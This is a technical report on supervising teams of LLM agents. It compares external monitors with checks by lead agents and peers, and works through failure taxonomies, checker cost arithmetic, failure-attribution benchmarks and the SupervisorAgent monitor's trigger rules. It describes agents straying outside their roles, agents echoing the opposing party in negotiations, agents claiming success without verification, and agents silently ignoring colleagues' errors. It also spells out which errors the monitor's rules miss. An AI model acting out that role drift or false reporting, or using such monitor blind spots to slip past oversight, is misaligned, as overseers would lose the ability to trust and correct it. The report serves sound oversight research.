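# Supervising Teams of LLM Agents: External Monitors Compared with Checks by Lead Agents and Peers

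## How teams of agents work, how they fail, and where a check can sit

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions and the record so far, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Most actions are *tool calls*, which are structured requests for ordinary software to do something, such as search the web or run a program. Others are *messages* to a user or another agent. A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents that exchange messages or share an environment to complete one task. Developers build these systems for long jobs because each agent can have its own instructions and tools, and a shorter record to read.

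The agents also depend on one another, so one agent's mistake can spoil the whole team's work. Runtime supervision means checking the work early enough to change what happens next. The check can come from an external monitor that takes no part in the task, a lead agent that checks its workers, or peers that check one another.

In an invented example, a user asks whether a national subsidy for rooftop solar panels led households to install more of them, and wants a chart and a one-page answer. A planner, a searcher and a coder share the job. The planner is the *orchestrator*, the lead agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The searcher finds documents and reports figures from them, and the coder writes and runs the analysis. A step is one pass through one agent's loop. The run takes 40 steps, with 6 by the planner, 20 by the searcher and 14 by the coder. The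 *trace* is the ordered record of every message, action and result. No agent reads the whole trace. For instance, the coder receives the searcher's figures but not the web pages they came from.

### Three failures in a 40-step run

At step 9 the searcher reports that the subsidy ended in 2019, but the page it has just read gives 2021. The coder splits the data at 2019 and finds no effect, and the planner writes that conclusion into the draft. Each later step is a reasonable response to what came before, but the answer is wrong. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which an agent commits one false statement to memory and it corrupts the reasoning of every agent downstream. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) documents a case in which a pipeline of agents had to estimate a probability. The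 later stages never checked that the earlier evidence had any substance, and the pipeline committed to a confident figure.

From step 14 to step 21, the searcher looks for a table in a long report by requesting the next page eight times, when one search for the table's title would have been enough. This is inefficiency, which means spending tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), steps or time without making progress. No single call is wrong, so a checker that looks at one call at a time finds no error. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent keeps searching a topic after finding the key information because a temporary subgoal has replaced the goal of the whole task.

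At step 31 the planner asks the searcher for a missing figure for 2022. The searcher replies with a new outline for the report and tells the coder to leave 2022 out. The message reads sensibly, but that decision was outside the searcher's role. *Confusion* means that an agent is uncertain of its next action or has lost track of facts, its role or its goal. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) calls the loss of role "role drift" and gives similar cases, such as a verifier that begins planning.

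Maliha and colleagues measured how often agents keep to their roles by running teams of ten and twelve agents on EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office workflows in which each role has its own permissions. With role instructions and no other control, an automated judge found 67% to 73% of turns consistent with the agent's role. The measure evidently picks up more than agents straying into one another's roles, because a single agent doing the whole job scored 66% to 68%, and it had no colleague whose work it could take over. The labels are also uncertain in borderline cases. *Drift No More* (2026) used language models to label turns from 200 conversations among ten agents, and the judges disagreed mostly over cases where an agent does something helpful that lies outside its authority.

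### Why length makes each failure worse

A longer run offers more occasions for a mistake, and even a small error rate per step adds up. A model that reads its own earlier mistakes also goes on to make more of them, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Prompting for self-verification did not fully remove the effect. In a test of this effect, Gemma3 12B saw only its most recent turns, and the smaller this window was, the longer the model kept working correctly. The window worked because each step of the test task depended only on the current state. The solar team cannot use it as freely, since the coder still needs the subsidy's end date at step 35.

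Wasted steps use more tokens in a long run because an agent normally rereads its whole record at every call. Suppose each of the eight pages adds 2,000 tokens to the searcher's record, and the searcher then makes six more calls. Unless the developer trims the record, the searcher rereads those 16,000 tokens six times, for a total of 96,000. Providers often charge less for text that a model has read before, which reduces the added cost. Lin and colleagues point out that long web pages and tool results can also bury the information that matters and derail the agent.

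The usual explanation for confusion is that an agent's role instruction stays the same length while the conversation around it grows, so the instruction has less and less influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the evidence for this and cites earlier work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Maliha and colleagues hypothesize that in a team, the growing text consists largely of other agents' planning, searching and checking, which an agent may start to imitate. They do not measure drift against length. *SPASM* (2026) hypothesizes a feedback loop in which one agent's slip enters the other agent's context, makes that agent drift the same way, and comes back amplified.

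The most direct measurement comes from *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 2,500 conversations in which a customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. An agent "echoes" when it drops its role and talks like its partner; a customer agent might begin to speak for the hotel, for example. Echoing became more likely as the number of turns increased, and it began on average at turn 7.6. This figure may not apply to the solar team, because its agents share one goal while a customer and a seller want different things.

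Long runs do not necessarily fail, either. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model worked through the MD5 checksum algorithm in 196 tool calls, each dependent on those before it, and presents this as evidence against pessimism about long runs. However, a checksum has an exact rule for every step, unlike research. Models also differ a great deal. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) examined agents that investigate computer outages. GPT-OSS-120B lost track of the conversation history in 24% of traces, and Gemini-3-Flash in none.

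### The MAST taxonomy of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which divides failures more finely than the broad headings of errors, inefficiency and confusion. Much later work draws on it. The researchers derived MAST from a close reading of 150 traces with expert human annotators, whose agreement was κ = 0.88. This statistic corrects for chance agreement: κ = (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues then built a language-model judge whose labels agreed well with the human ones, and used it to extend the work to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

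| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Resetting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; derailing from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
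| Task verification | Stopping too early; verifying incompletely or not at all; verifying incorrectly |

Verification accounts for three of the 14 modes and a little under a quarter of the failures found. A checker could also have caught the repeated page commands, which MAST lists under system design, and the searcher's new outline at step 31, which breaks its role specification. The verification share therefore doesn't measure how many failures better checking could remove. The false date has no mode of its own and is included in the taxonomy only because nobody verified it.

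Frequent failures are also not always harmful. Sebin and colleagues, a group that includes some of MAST's creators, applied the taxonomy to 310 traces from three newer models, each running as a single agent. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2, because an engineer who has applied a fix has good reason to query the same metric again. A monitor that stopped every repetition would have interrupted mostly sound work. Sebin and colleagues name incorrect verification, in which the agent announces success without checking it against the facts, as the strongest predictor of failure across all three models. But their article also lists it among the modes from which a run can recover, so the finding is better read as a correlation than as proof that incorrect verification causes runs to fail.

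MAST is also based on systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep their information private, and finds that MAST does not cover some of their failures. The solar team's agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, so the taxonomy fits that team.

### Three places for a check

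| | External monitor | Hierarchical validation | Peer validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A component outside the team | The planner | The searcher or the coder |
| What the checker sees | Whatever the developer connects, up to the whole trace | The plan, the assignments and the results that workers hand in | Messages from colleagues, and its own part of the work |
| Does it also do the task? | No | Yes: it plans, assigns or combines | Yes: it does a part |
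| When it can act | After any step | When a worker reports, or at its next planning turn | At its own turn, in a review, debate or vote |

An *external monitor* watches the agents' messages and actions and does none of the task itself. Some monitors only raise an alarm. Others can intervene, which means changing the run in any way, such as by giving a hint, correcting a result, or resetting or stopping the run. With access to the full trace, a monitor could compare the date in the searcher's message with the page, count the page commands, and check the message at step 31 against the searcher's instructions. Lin and colleagues' SupervisorAgent is a monitor of this kind.

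In *hierarchical validation*, the checker is a lead agent that also plans, assigns or combines the work it checks. Unlike an outsider, the planner already has a record of what it asked for and why. But it sees only the searcher's report unless it also opens the page, and it has no chance to intervene during the eight page commands, which the searcher issues between two reports. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) calls the manager a natural checkpoint because all communication passes through it, and a single point of failure for the same reason. A planner that has misunderstood the user's question will approve work that answers the wrong question.

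In *peer validation*, agents of equal standing check each other's work while also doing part of the task. The coder might notice that installations jumped in 2020 and query the 2019 date, because it has data that the planner may not have. However, Wibowo and Polyzos note that agents can detect a colleague's error and stay silent because nothing in their role requires them to object. They cite work in which explicit instructions to challenge suspicious output recovered performance lost to faulty agents.

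A check in any of the three designs can be blocking or parallel. A *blocking check* must finish before the next step begins, so the coder would wait at step 9 until somebody had confirmed the date. A *parallel check* runs while the agents keep working, so its verdict might arrive at step 13, after the coder had already based some work on 2019. ATC, the controller that Maliha and colleagues built to counter role drift, is a blocking external monitor. It scores each proposed message, has a model rewrite those that overstep the sender's role, and scores the new version before any other agent can read it.

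Real systems do not always fit the table. Suppose the planner keeps a list of open subtasks and checks every few steps whether the team is making progress. This resembles external monitoring, but the planner also wrote the plan it measures progress against, so it is hierarchical validation. If the developer moves the same check into a separate program that has no role in planning, that program is an external monitor, even if it sends its alarms to the planner.

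A reviewer added to the team is harder to classify, because its role depends on what it does rather than on its title. If it only reads the coder's program and comments on it, it is an external monitor with a narrow view, even though it takes turns in the conversation like the other agents. Once it repairs the program itself or takes over some of the searching, it is doing part of the task, and its reviews become peer validation. The Guard agent in AWorld, an agent framework, is a borderline case. Lin and colleagues describe it as an agent that AWorld invokes at key steps, mainly to verify facts, and in a research task that can look very much like doing the research again. Guard narrowly qualifies as an external monitor because it supplies a verdict and no part of the answer.

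The word "supervisor" is also ambiguous. Lin and colleagues use it for an external monitor, while Wibowo and Polyzos use it for a manager with workers under it.

### Process supervision and grading the final answer

"Process supervision" is also the name of a training method in which people or a scoring model judge each step in a chain of reasoning, and training rewards the steps that score well. This method changes the model's weights, usually long before deployment, while runtime supervision changes the run but not the weights. Wibowo and Polyzos use the phrase in both senses, for reward models that verify reasoning steps and for rules that test the inputs and outputs of each stage in a workflow. A developer can also use a scoring model built for training as a runtime monitor by connecting its scores to a running system.

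Grading only the final answer differs from both because it happens after the team has finished. A grader could reject the finished solar report for the wrong date, but the team would already have taken all 40 steps, and the grader would not know that the trouble began at step 9. The grader may also miss the problem entirely. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiations, 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and they searched for echoing only among those. Every customer agent they caught arguing the seller's side had therefore already passed a check on whether the task was complete.

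## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

A check catches some errors, raises some false alarms and uses tokens. The calculation below uses invented rates to show how these combine and which of them a developer most needs to measure. Measured rates follow it.

### Accumulated error

Suppose each step has a probability e of containing a fatal error, meaning one that ruins the final result unless somebody repairs it. If errors at different steps are independent, a run of n steps succeeds with probability

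(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 2%, a 40-step run like the solar team's succeeds 45% of the time. Now add a checker with catch rate c, the share of real errors that it flags, and assume that the team repairs every flagged error perfectly. A fatal error now survives at any given step with probability e(1 − c), so the run succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

A catch rate of 60% lowers the surviving error rate from 2% to 0.8% per step and raises success to 73%.

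The most generous assumption here is that every repair works. If only half do, the checker is worth no more than one that catches 30% of errors and always repairs them, and the success rate is 57%. A checker may also miss the same errors as the agents, particularly if it runs on the same model. Some errors can't be seen when they happen. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, when repairing it means redoing everything since.

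The benefit of a checker also depends on how errors are spread across tasks. Suppose the agents never make a fatal error on the easy half of the tasks but make one at 4% of steps on the other half. The average is still 2%, but the same checker now raises overall success from 60% to 76%, a gain of 16 points instead of 28, because it can't improve results on the easy tasks.

Finally, the formula assumes that every failure results from at least one bad step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested this on 596 failed runs by a customer-service agent. They checked whether the correct actions could still have reached the goal at each point in a run. Only 11% of the failures had a step that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while it could still have finished the job.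 The share of failures with such a fatal step ranged from 0% to 87% across the agents and benchmarks they examined. Where that share is low, a checker has to notice that the agent left something undone, and a rate of fatal errors per step describes the problem poorly.

### False alarms

Suppose the checker also flags 5% of sound steps. A 40-step run that continues to the end despite any errors has on average 39.2 sound steps and 0.8 fatal errors. On average, the checker therefore raises about two false alarms per run (39.2 × 0.05) and catches about 0.5 fatal errors (0.8 × 0.6), so only about 20% of its alarms are correct. Even a run with no errors has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm.

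This happens because errors are rare, and it happens with real detectors too. Naagarajan and Streif built one that compares an agent's internal activations with those from successful runs, and set it to flag 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, a quarter of its alerts are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% are. Both figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures, close to the 60% in the invented example. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace the reviewer.

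A false alarm always costs some attention, but it does more damage when an agent responds by changing something that was right. Let f be the false alarm rate and h the share of false alarms that spoil a sound step. The probability of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − c) − (1 − e)fh)ⁿ

If a tenth of false alarms spoil a step, success falls from 73% to 59%. Half of the checker's benefit has gone.

The check still raises success if ec is greater than (1 − e)fh. With these figures, it stops helping once about a quarter of false alarms do damage. The margin is narrower for better agents, because they make fewer errors for the check to catch and take more correct steps that false alarms can damage. If a new model cuts the fatal error rate to 0.5%, 82% of runs succeed without a check. With the same checker, and a tenth of false alarms still doing damage, only 76% succeed. Developers who upgrade their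 agents should therefore test the checker again, since it may now lower the success rate.

### The cost of reading

If each step of a 40-step run adds 2,000 tokens to the trace, a checker that reads every step once reads 80,000 tokens. A checker that rereads the whole trace after every step reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1.64 million tokens. The first total grows in proportion to the length of the run, and the second grows roughly with the square of the length.

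The solar team's own reading gives a sense of scale. If the planner, searcher and coder each reread only their own earlier steps, they read about 592,000 tokens between them. Reading each step once adds 14% to that, while rereading everything nearly quadruples the total. Dividing the tokens per run by the success rate gives the cost of one successful run:

| | Tokens per run | Success | Tokens per successful run |
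|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 592,000 | 45% | 1.33 million |
| Check reads each step once | 672,000 | 59% | 1.13 million |
| Check rereads the trace at every step | 2.23 million | 59% | 3.75 million |

The table gives both checkers the same accuracy, although one that rereads everything would presumably catch more. But even if it made every run succeed, each success would use 2.23 million tokens, more than with no check at all. Discounts for text the model has already read would narrow the gap. The table also leaves out the checker's own output and the tokens used for repairs. Above all, it counts only tokens, and a wrong report on a national subsidy could cost its reader far more than the tokens used to write it.

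Measured token use shows the same pattern. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared ways of finding the error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading the whole log in one prompt took about 53,000 tokens per run, while asking about each step in turn took 950,000.

One compromise between the two extremes is for the checker to reread the whole trace only at every fifth step. It reads 360,000 tokens over the run this way, but an error can go unchecked for up to four more steps. Another is to trigger checks with rules that take little compute, as Lin and colleagues do because they consider checking every interaction prohibitively expensive.

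### Naming the error in a failed run

The catch rate is the hardest of these quantities to guess. The largest body of evidence on it comes from a related problem, *failure attribution*, in which a model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems working on web research and similar questions. The CaptainAgent algorithm built 126 of the systems, one for each task, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

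The target is the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. The definition depends on what would have happened after a correction, but as *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) notes, the experts judged this by reading the logs, and nobody corrected the step and ran the system again.

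Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods of finding the error in a log, mainly with GPT-4o. The first gives the model the whole log at once. The second shows it the log step by step and stops at the first step that the model calls a mistake. The third is a binary search, in which the model repeatedly chooses the half of the log that it thinks contains the error. Giving the model the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, and on the Magentic-One logs going step by step was best for identifying the step. But accuracy for steps was very low. When the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task, which a live checker wouldn't have either, all three methods did worse on the short logs than picking a step at random, and the best reached 9% on the Magentic-One logs. Naagarajan and Streif later calculated that always naming the last step would have scored 12%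 on the Magentic-One logs.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, named the right step in 3% to 12% of the Magentic-One logs when given the task directly. Better procedures have helped much more. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3% on these logs when it read each one in a single pass, and 36% with RAFFLES, a method that investigates candidate steps over several rounds.

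Two other methods from 2026 work backwards from the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which traces which steps supplied information to the final answer and marks where a mistake entered, spread or was corrected. It checks for loops separately. This produces at most four suspects, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run. CoLFA, Luo and colleagues' own method, follows handoffs between agents and details that recur. In the solar run, for example, the year 2019 could link the coder's analysis to the searcher's message. CoLFA then shows the model mainly the linked steps, which makes it inexpensive to run as well as accurate.

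The table gives the percentage of Who&When logs for which each method named the right agent and the right step.

| Method and model | Given the correct answer? | CaptainAgent logs: agent | CaptainAgent logs: step | Magentic-One logs: agent | Magentic-One logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Whole log at once, GPT-4o | No | 51 | 14 | 53 | 4 |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | No | 26 | 15 | 33 | 9 |
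| Binary search, GPT-4o | No | 30 | 17 | 36 | 7 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 67 | 50 | 74 | 33 |
| CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 68 | 55 | 62 | 29 |
| RAFFLES, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 65 | 48 | 62 | 36 |

The ranking of the best methods on the Magentic-One logs is uncertain, because RAFFLES was right on 21 of 58 logs and EMFA on 19, and a 95% interval around the RAFFLES result runs from about 25% to 49%. EMFA also worked without being given the correct answer. On the longer runs for which Luo and colleagues measured reading costs, the best method identified the exact step 24% of the time and came within five steps 36% of the time.

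Some researchers train a specialised model instead. *AgenTracer* (2025) produced its training labels automatically, by planting errors in runs and by replaying failed runs with corrections. Its 8-billion-parameter model outperformed much larger general models on Who&When, and its feedback improved existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. This is evidence that identifying errors can lead to better work, although the feedback was based on finished runs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions how reliable such automatic labels are, and provides a benchmark with expert labels that allows for more than one reasonable answer.

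Training also seems to transfer poorly to unfamiliar systems. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is trained to recognise decisive errors from a language model's internal states. It identified the right step in 91% of runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other runs from that benchmark. On the Magentic-One logs, it managed 33% after training on a separate dataset. Part of the difference arises because a random choice is right 26% of the time on Who&When Pro and 6% on the Magentic-One logs.

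### Catching an error live

These percentages don't measure how often a live checker would catch errors. A model that reads a finished log has two kinds of information that a live checker lacks: the fact that the run failed, and the later steps in which the consequences appear. Who&When also contains only failed runs, so its scores don't reflect how often a method would wrongly flag a sound run.

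The live task is easier in other respects. If the searcher reports the wrong date at step 9 and the alarm comes at step 10, attribution scoring counts that as a miss, but the team can still fix the date before the coder has built much on it. A live checker also doesn't have to decide which of several errors was decisive. Naagarajan and Streif report that in another benchmark, TRAIL, 81% of traces contain more than one labelled error, and catching any of them might help.

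Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested live detection in *AgentForesight*. After each step, their auditor is given only the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted to do this, identified the decisive step in 54% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 43% of sound ones. A small model they trained for the task identified the step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in only 2.4% of sound ones.

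One of their examples resembles the solar team's false date. A search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton, and the manager passed the error on. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never raised an alarm, while Gemini-3-Flash raised one too early, over a harmless thought in the manager's plan.

The trained auditor's result is encouraging, but a developer would probably see worse performance in practice. The test runs came from the same collection as the training runs. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built the set of sound runs, they left out successful runs that contained invalid tool calls or strayed from their subgoals, which are the runs most likely to cause false alarms. The auditor was also much weaker on open-ended research tasks than on mathematics and coding.

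A catch rate of 60% therefore looks attainable on familiar kinds of work. For long runs by an unfamiliar team, a developer might more safely assume that the checker will catch a third of errors. With the invented false alarm figures, that would raise success from 45% to only 48%. Reducing false alarms would then help as much as catching more errors, since success would reach 58% if the checker still caught a third of errors but did no damage.

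### Testing a checker on your own system

Published rates depend so much on the agents, the tasks and the labels that a developer needs to measure them again. It is cheapest to start with old traces, including successful ones. The developer can show the checker each trace one step at a time and hide everything that follows, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did. The checker should continue to the end of every trace, even after an alarm, so that later false alarms count too. People then need to label the real errors in a sample of these runs, ideally without seeing the checker's verdicts.

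Old traces may contain few errors whose position is known, so the next step is to seed some. A developer can take a successful run, replace one step with a faulty version and let the team continue from there. For the solar team, this could mean changing 2021 to 2019 in the searcher's message at step 9. Other seeds should imitate loops and departures from role, because a checker that is good at catching false facts may miss both. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues discarded seeded runs in which the team recovered by itself. A developer should count these runs, because they show how often a check would be unnecessary. Seeded errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the developer should record the two catch rates separately.

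Both tests need a simple baseline. Naagarajan and Streif compare every method with rules that read no content, such as always naming the last step or treating long runs as failures. This comparison can show that a method adds little. When they asked a language model to judge whether each of 660 runs had failed, it labelled 99% of them as failures. It therefore caught nearly all the failures, but about a tenth of the runs had succeeded, and its confidence scores ranked the runs no better than chance.

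Replay can't show whether an alarm leads to a better result, so the last test is to run the same tasks live with and without the checker, at equal total tokens. The team without a checker should be free to use the spare tokens for more steps or further attempts, which can be a strong alternative. Without the checker that rereads everything, the same tokens would cover three complete runs of the solar team instead of one. If each run has a 45% chance of success and they fail independently, at least one succeeds 83% of the time, although somebody still has to recognise which. A third group of runs, with the same number of alarms at random moments, would show whether the checker's judgement helps or whether any interruption makes the agents look again.

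The report on the test should give these figures, each with a 95% interval:

- the catch rate, separately for natural and seeded errors, and how many steps passed before each alarm
- the false alarm rate per sound step, and the share of sound runs with at least one false alarm
- the success rate with and without the checker
- total tokens per run and per success, including the checker's reading and any repairs.

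The intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, because steps in the same run are not independent. About 90 seeded errors, each in a different run, are enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within 10 points either way. Comparing success rates takes more runs. A developer needs roughly 200 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 59%, or somewhat fewer if both groups attempt the same tasks and the analysis compares them task by task. A trial on 20 tasks can identify a checker that constantly interrupts sound work, but it can't show that a moderately good one is worth having.

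## Building an external monitor: what it reads, when it is called, what it may do

To avoid the cost of checking every step with a language model, Lin and colleagues built SupervisorAgent to apply a few simple rules to each step using ordinary code. It calls a language model only when a rule is triggered. The model then reads a short description of the situation and chooses from a few permitted actions. Because Lin and colleagues published the rules, thresholds and prompts, a reader can work out in advance much of what the monitor will catch and miss.

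The main tests used Smolagents, an open-source library in which a manager agent can hand web research to search agents. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions span three levels of difficulty and require web searches, file reading and other tool use.

### What the monitor reads

SupervisorAgent watches messages between agents, results from tools, and information that agents retrieve from memory. A message can pass a false statement from one agent to another, as when the searcher's wrong date reaches the solar team's coder. A tool can return something wrong or out of date, and a stored note may have been false when it was written.

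In the code, all three channels become one stream of records. Each record covers one step and holds the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, any error, and the *observation*, which is whatever the tool or colleague returned. SupervisorAgent intercepts the record before the agent's next step, so it acts as a blocking check whenever a rule calls the model. For most calls, the code assembles a context with five parts:

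W = (N, G, L, T, S)

N is the agent's name, G is the global task and L is the agent's local task. T is the local trace, which lists the agent's recent actions with summaries of what they returned, and S summarises the latest step. For the solar team at step 18, N would be the searcher, G the user's question about the subsidy, L the planner's request for a table, T the recent page commands, and S a summary of the page that has just arrived.

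When the model diagnoses inefficiency, the code also gives it the global trace, which covers all the agents' interactions, because a search that looks sensible within one agent's assignment can repeat work another agent has already done. When the model compresses an overlong observation, it receives only that observation. Lin and colleagues tell it not to guess the agent's task, so that it keeps information that could be useful for any task.

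Summaries give the monitor less to read, but they also limit what it can check. If the summary of a web page omits the subsidy's end date, the model can't check the searcher's claim against that date, even if a rule calls the model at the right moment.

### The rules that call the model

Lin and colleagues describe three triggers: explicit errors, inefficient behaviour and overlong observations. Their appendix adds a fourth, for search agents' final reports. The filter checks the rules in the order of this table and stops at the first one that fires.

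| Trigger | Threshold in the GAIA tests | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Final report from a search agent | The text contains a marker for a summary of work | Replace the report with a condensed one |
| Explicit error | Any error, except known minor tool failures | Give guidance, correct the observation or run a verification |
| Inefficient behaviour | Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve the step or give guidance |
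| Overlong observation | More than 3,000 characters | Replace the observation with a compressed one |

The inefficiency rule is partly a timer, since it sends every eighth step to the model whether or not anything looks wrong. On most of the benchmarks with shorter tasks, the timer fires every fourth step and three identical calls count as a loop. Lin and colleagues raised the length threshold to 10,000 characters for OAgents, a framework whose tools and memory produce long outputs. Changing the threshold made little difference on a sample of 30 GAIA tasks run with Smolagents.

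In the solar run, the searcher's fifth identical page request, at step 18, counts as a loop under the rule's pseudocode, which compares only the calls. The model could then suggest searching for the table's title, which would save the remaining three requests. The written description of the rule also mentions identical observations. Since every page is different, that version would not detect a loop and would leave the problem to the timer. Anyone who builds such a rule has to choose between the two versions. The stricter one interrupts sound work less often but misses an agent that pages through a long document.

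The false date sets off none of the three main triggers. The searcher's statement is fluent and short, no program has crashed, and the searcher has not repeated a call. If the statement appears in a final report, the additional rule passes the report to the model, but only to be condensed. The model doesn't have the original page, so it would probably keep the false date. If the timer happened to fire at step 9, the model would have to judge whether the searcher was making progress, and it would seem to be, because it had just found a date. The monitor would miss the searcher's departure from its role at step 31 for similar reasons.

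*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* similarly criticizes SupervisorAgent for targeting problems that are easy to fix, such as errors and repeated actions. The rules may also become less useful as agents improve. Lin and colleagues' logs show that the weaker Qwen3-235B set off the error rule much more often than GPT-4.1, through basic mistakes such as malformed tool calls. Lin and colleagues warn that stronger models may make logical errors too subtle for the filter. Monitors triggered by an agent's uncertainty are meant to catch some of these errors.

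Other monitors use rules that look at a longer stretch of work. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, which counts how many steps in a row a coding agent stays in one phase. In runs without intervention, the longest stay averaged 5.64 steps when the agent resolved the issue and 7.61 when it did not, so LivePlan treats seven steps as stagnation. Taking the threshold from old runs is better than guessing it, but these averages are close together, so the rule will presumably interrupt some runs that were going well.

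*AgentTether* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a moving average of recent scores, so one exploratory step can't set it off. In *AlphaLab* (2026), a system of agents that researches optimisation problems, a supervisor steps in when more than 40% of recent experiments have failed. A failure rate that high can reveal a fault that affects the whole project, such as a mistaken instruction, but only after several experiments have failed.

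### What the monitor may do

SupervisorAgent's four actions differ in how much they change. Approval lets the agent continue. Guidance adds a hint to the end of the observation. Correction replaces the whole observation and includes a note that the supervisor has changed it. Verification sends a question to a separate agent with its own tools, and the code adds that agent's findings to the observation.

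When the inefficiency rule fires, the prompt describes the alarm as a reason to review the agent's work, not as proof of a problem. The model has to weigh letting the agent finish against interrupting it and starting on a new path. In the prompt's example, an agent on page 10 of 13 should carry on, even if a quicker method existed at the start. This caution matters because successful agents also repeat themselves, as Kimi-K2 did.

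The error rule is less flexible, because the model is not allowed to approve a step that contains an error. Every crash therefore gets a response, but some of those responses will be unnecessary. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studies errors that agents recover from without help, and notes that builders of other monitors have seen those monitors give redundant guidance.

A monitor can also get stuck in a loop with an agent that ignores its advice. Lin and colleagues therefore allow at most two rounds of guidance per subtask, and LivePlan stops after five consecutive interventions. With these limits, some agents stay stuck in their own loops.

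Of the four actions, a correction carries the most risk, because the agent never sees the original. A bad hint leaves the evidence in place, so the agent may still notice the conflict. The monitor in *AgentTether* must choose the least disruptive response, and it adds its corrections to the tool result. The supervisor in *AlphaLab* makes a broader change by editing a shared file of domain knowledge. It records each edit in version control so that people can trace and reverse it.

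SupervisorAgent cannot undo a step or stop the run, and it receives the record of a tool call only after the tool has run. If the solar team's coder deleted its data, the monitor could suggest downloading the data again but couldn't have prevented the deletion.

### One run, step by step

Lin and colleagues publish logs for a GAIA question at the hardest level. The question includes a picture of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat is mentioned in a brand ambassador's story that the harness brand added to its website on December 8, 2022.

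In the run with SupervisorAgent, the search agent looked for the story on the blog of the brand Ruffwear. The ambassador section had 82 pages, and the agent's repeated page commands triggered the inefficiency rule. SupervisorAgent's model found no sign that the agent was close to the right entry, and instructed it to stop paging and search for the brand, the word "ambassador" and the date. When the rule fired again, the model approved the agent's work. The model also compressed eight observations during the run.

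The search agent found the story, an account of camping in the snow, and submitted a report of 47,902 characters. The monitor condensed the report to 1,438 characters for the manager and kept the passage that mentions bacon.

Without the monitor, the manager sent out three search agents. The first used the page command ten times, the second tried archived copies of the website and used the command seven times, and the third made eight web searches. The final answer was "Unable to determine". Lin and colleagues attribute the first agent's failure to its paging, but all three agents were looking for stories from a different brand, RC Pets, so faster searching would not have found a Ruffwear story.

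The published log contains no evidence that the monitor corrected the brand, since the monitor's first piece of guidance already refers to Ruffwear. The example shows how guidance can shorten a search, but not that it rescued a failing run. The other run failed because of a plausible false statement, and SupervisorAgent has no rule for such statements.

### Results on GAIA

In the main test, the agents and the monitor all used GPT-4.1 on 165 GAIA tasks. Adding SupervisorAgent reduced mean token use by 30% and left the success rate unchanged at 50.91%.

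| Level | Tasks | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor | Mean tokens without | Mean tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 33 | 33 | 299,000 | 258,000 |
| 2 | 86 | 46 | 44 | 620,000 | 405,000 |
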